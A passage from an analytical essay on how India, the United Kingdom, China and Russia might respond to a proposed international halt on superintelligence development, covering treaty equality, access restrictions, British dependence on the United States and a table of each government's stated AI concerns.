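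India would look closely at how an agreement treated countries that were behind in AI. It refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty because its rules were unequal. A single ceiling on AI capabilities for all countries would be different, because India could still reach the same level as the United States and China. Restrictions on buying chips would be more like the nuclear treaty if they let the two leaders keep their existing stocks. India would also object to a governing council on which only the United States and China had seats.

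A deal between Washington and Beijing that restricted access to AI without halting its development could be worse for India than a halt. Bharath Reddy, a researcher at the Takshashila Institution in Bangalore, doubts that the two will limit AI capabilities, because any company or country that held back alone would put itself at a disadvantage. In The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems*, he suggests that they could regulate access instead, for example by requiring developers to verify who uses their most dangerous models. He reports that Chinese officials have discussed restricting overseas access to their country's best models. Reddy sees safety benefits in such rules. But if both superpowers restricted access, India could lose its American supplier and its Chinese alternative while they kept developing AI.

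India would therefore probably join a halt that had equal rules and gave it a real role in running it, and refuse one that divided countries into two classes. After joining, it would have little reason to break the halt itself, although it might resist intrusive inspections, as it has in nuclear matters. It is unlikely to sacrifice much to restrain the United States, because American companies are important customers of its software industry, and American technology and military cooperation help it against China. India's size would still make it valuable to a coalition, especially one with a population threshold like that of the draft treaty for middle powers, so it could ask the other members for major concessions.

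### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has better reasons than China, Russia or India to expect good treatment from an American winner of the race to superintelligence. Britain and the United States have shared intelligence since the Second World War. British submarines carry American-made Trident missiles from a shared stock, although Britain builds its own warheads and decides for itself whether to fire them. In September 2025 the two governments signed a technology agreement, and American companies promised to invest about £31 billion in Britain.

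This closeness also makes Britain dependent. Britain would struggle to maintain its nuclear force for long without American help, so the force protects it less against the United States than against any other country. Its access to American AI isn't secure either, as the Fable 5 order showed. The government's AI plan of January 2025 said the country should be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", and ministers later set aside up to £500 million for a unit to support British AI companies. This is a hedge against dependence, but American companies spend more than £500 million on AI in a day.

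The British government has been more interested in dangerous uses of AI than in who controls it. It founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023, and in February 2025 renamed it the AI Security Institute to stress threats such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime. That month, Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, which China and India signed. British officials said the text was too vague about global governance and did too little about national security.

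In December 2025 more than 100 UK parliamentarians supported a call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. One of them, the former defense secretary Des Browne, said superintelligence would be the most dangerous technological development since nuclear weapons. The government replied that existing rules covered AI. The campaign was mainly about AI that nobody could control, so it doesn't show that British politicians are worried about American power.

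Even a much more suspicious Britain would hesitate to act alone. Suppose it values an American victory at 80 if the United States keeps its promises and at 0 if it doesn't. Britain gains only 3 from a halt if it fully trusts those promises, and 31 if it thinks there is a 50% chance they will be kept. If opposing the United States meant losing 20 in intelligence, military support and investment, then at even odds of betrayal Britain should do so only if that raised the chance of a halt by about 65 percentage points. Even if it were certain of betrayal, it would need to raise the chance by 34 points, which is more than its influence could achieve.

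Britain would probably join a halt that the United States had accepted, and would almost certainly comply with it, but it would be unlikely to join one against American wishes. Its most useful contribution would be expertise, since its AI Security Institute has tested many leading models and could help design inspections. That would require little of Britain and might even please Washington, but it would not help to make an unwilling United States stop.

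### The reasons governments give

The table summarizes which dangers each government has stressed in public and what it has asked for.

| | Main concerns | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| **China** | Human control of AI; rules that put one country's security first | Talks, a new international body and fewer chip controls |
| **Russia** | Foreign monopoly and dependence | Its own AI and partners in Asia |
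| **India** | Unequal access and loss of sovereignty | Shared technology and a voice in the rules |
| **United Kingdom** | Misuse and threats to national security | Tests of advanced models and American investment |

Worries about monopoly, access and sovereignty are common. In July 2025 the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes China, Russia and India, called for AI governance centered on the United Nations and for developing countries to have fair access to the technology. These worries are related to fear of dominance, but they mostly concern AI that already exists or will exist soon. A government can want to buy chips or avoid depending on a foreign supplier without fearing that another country will become too powerful to resist.

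Public statements may understate the fear of AI dominance. A state that is behind has good reason to talk about shared dangers, because the leader can dismiss other concerns as an attempt to slow it down, as Trump did in September. Xi told Trump at their summit that their countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Two years earlier, Chinese delegates had treated loss of control as an academic question. China may have become more worried about this risk since then, especially after the incidents of 2026, or it may have found a more persuasive argument for limiting American progress.

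All four governments are trying to get more AI, by building it, buying it or attracting foreign companies. This is what one would expect from states that fear dependence and see no credible offer of a halt. If the United States made such an offer, their behavior might change quickly, especially China's. For now, fear of falling behind gives them a reason to race.
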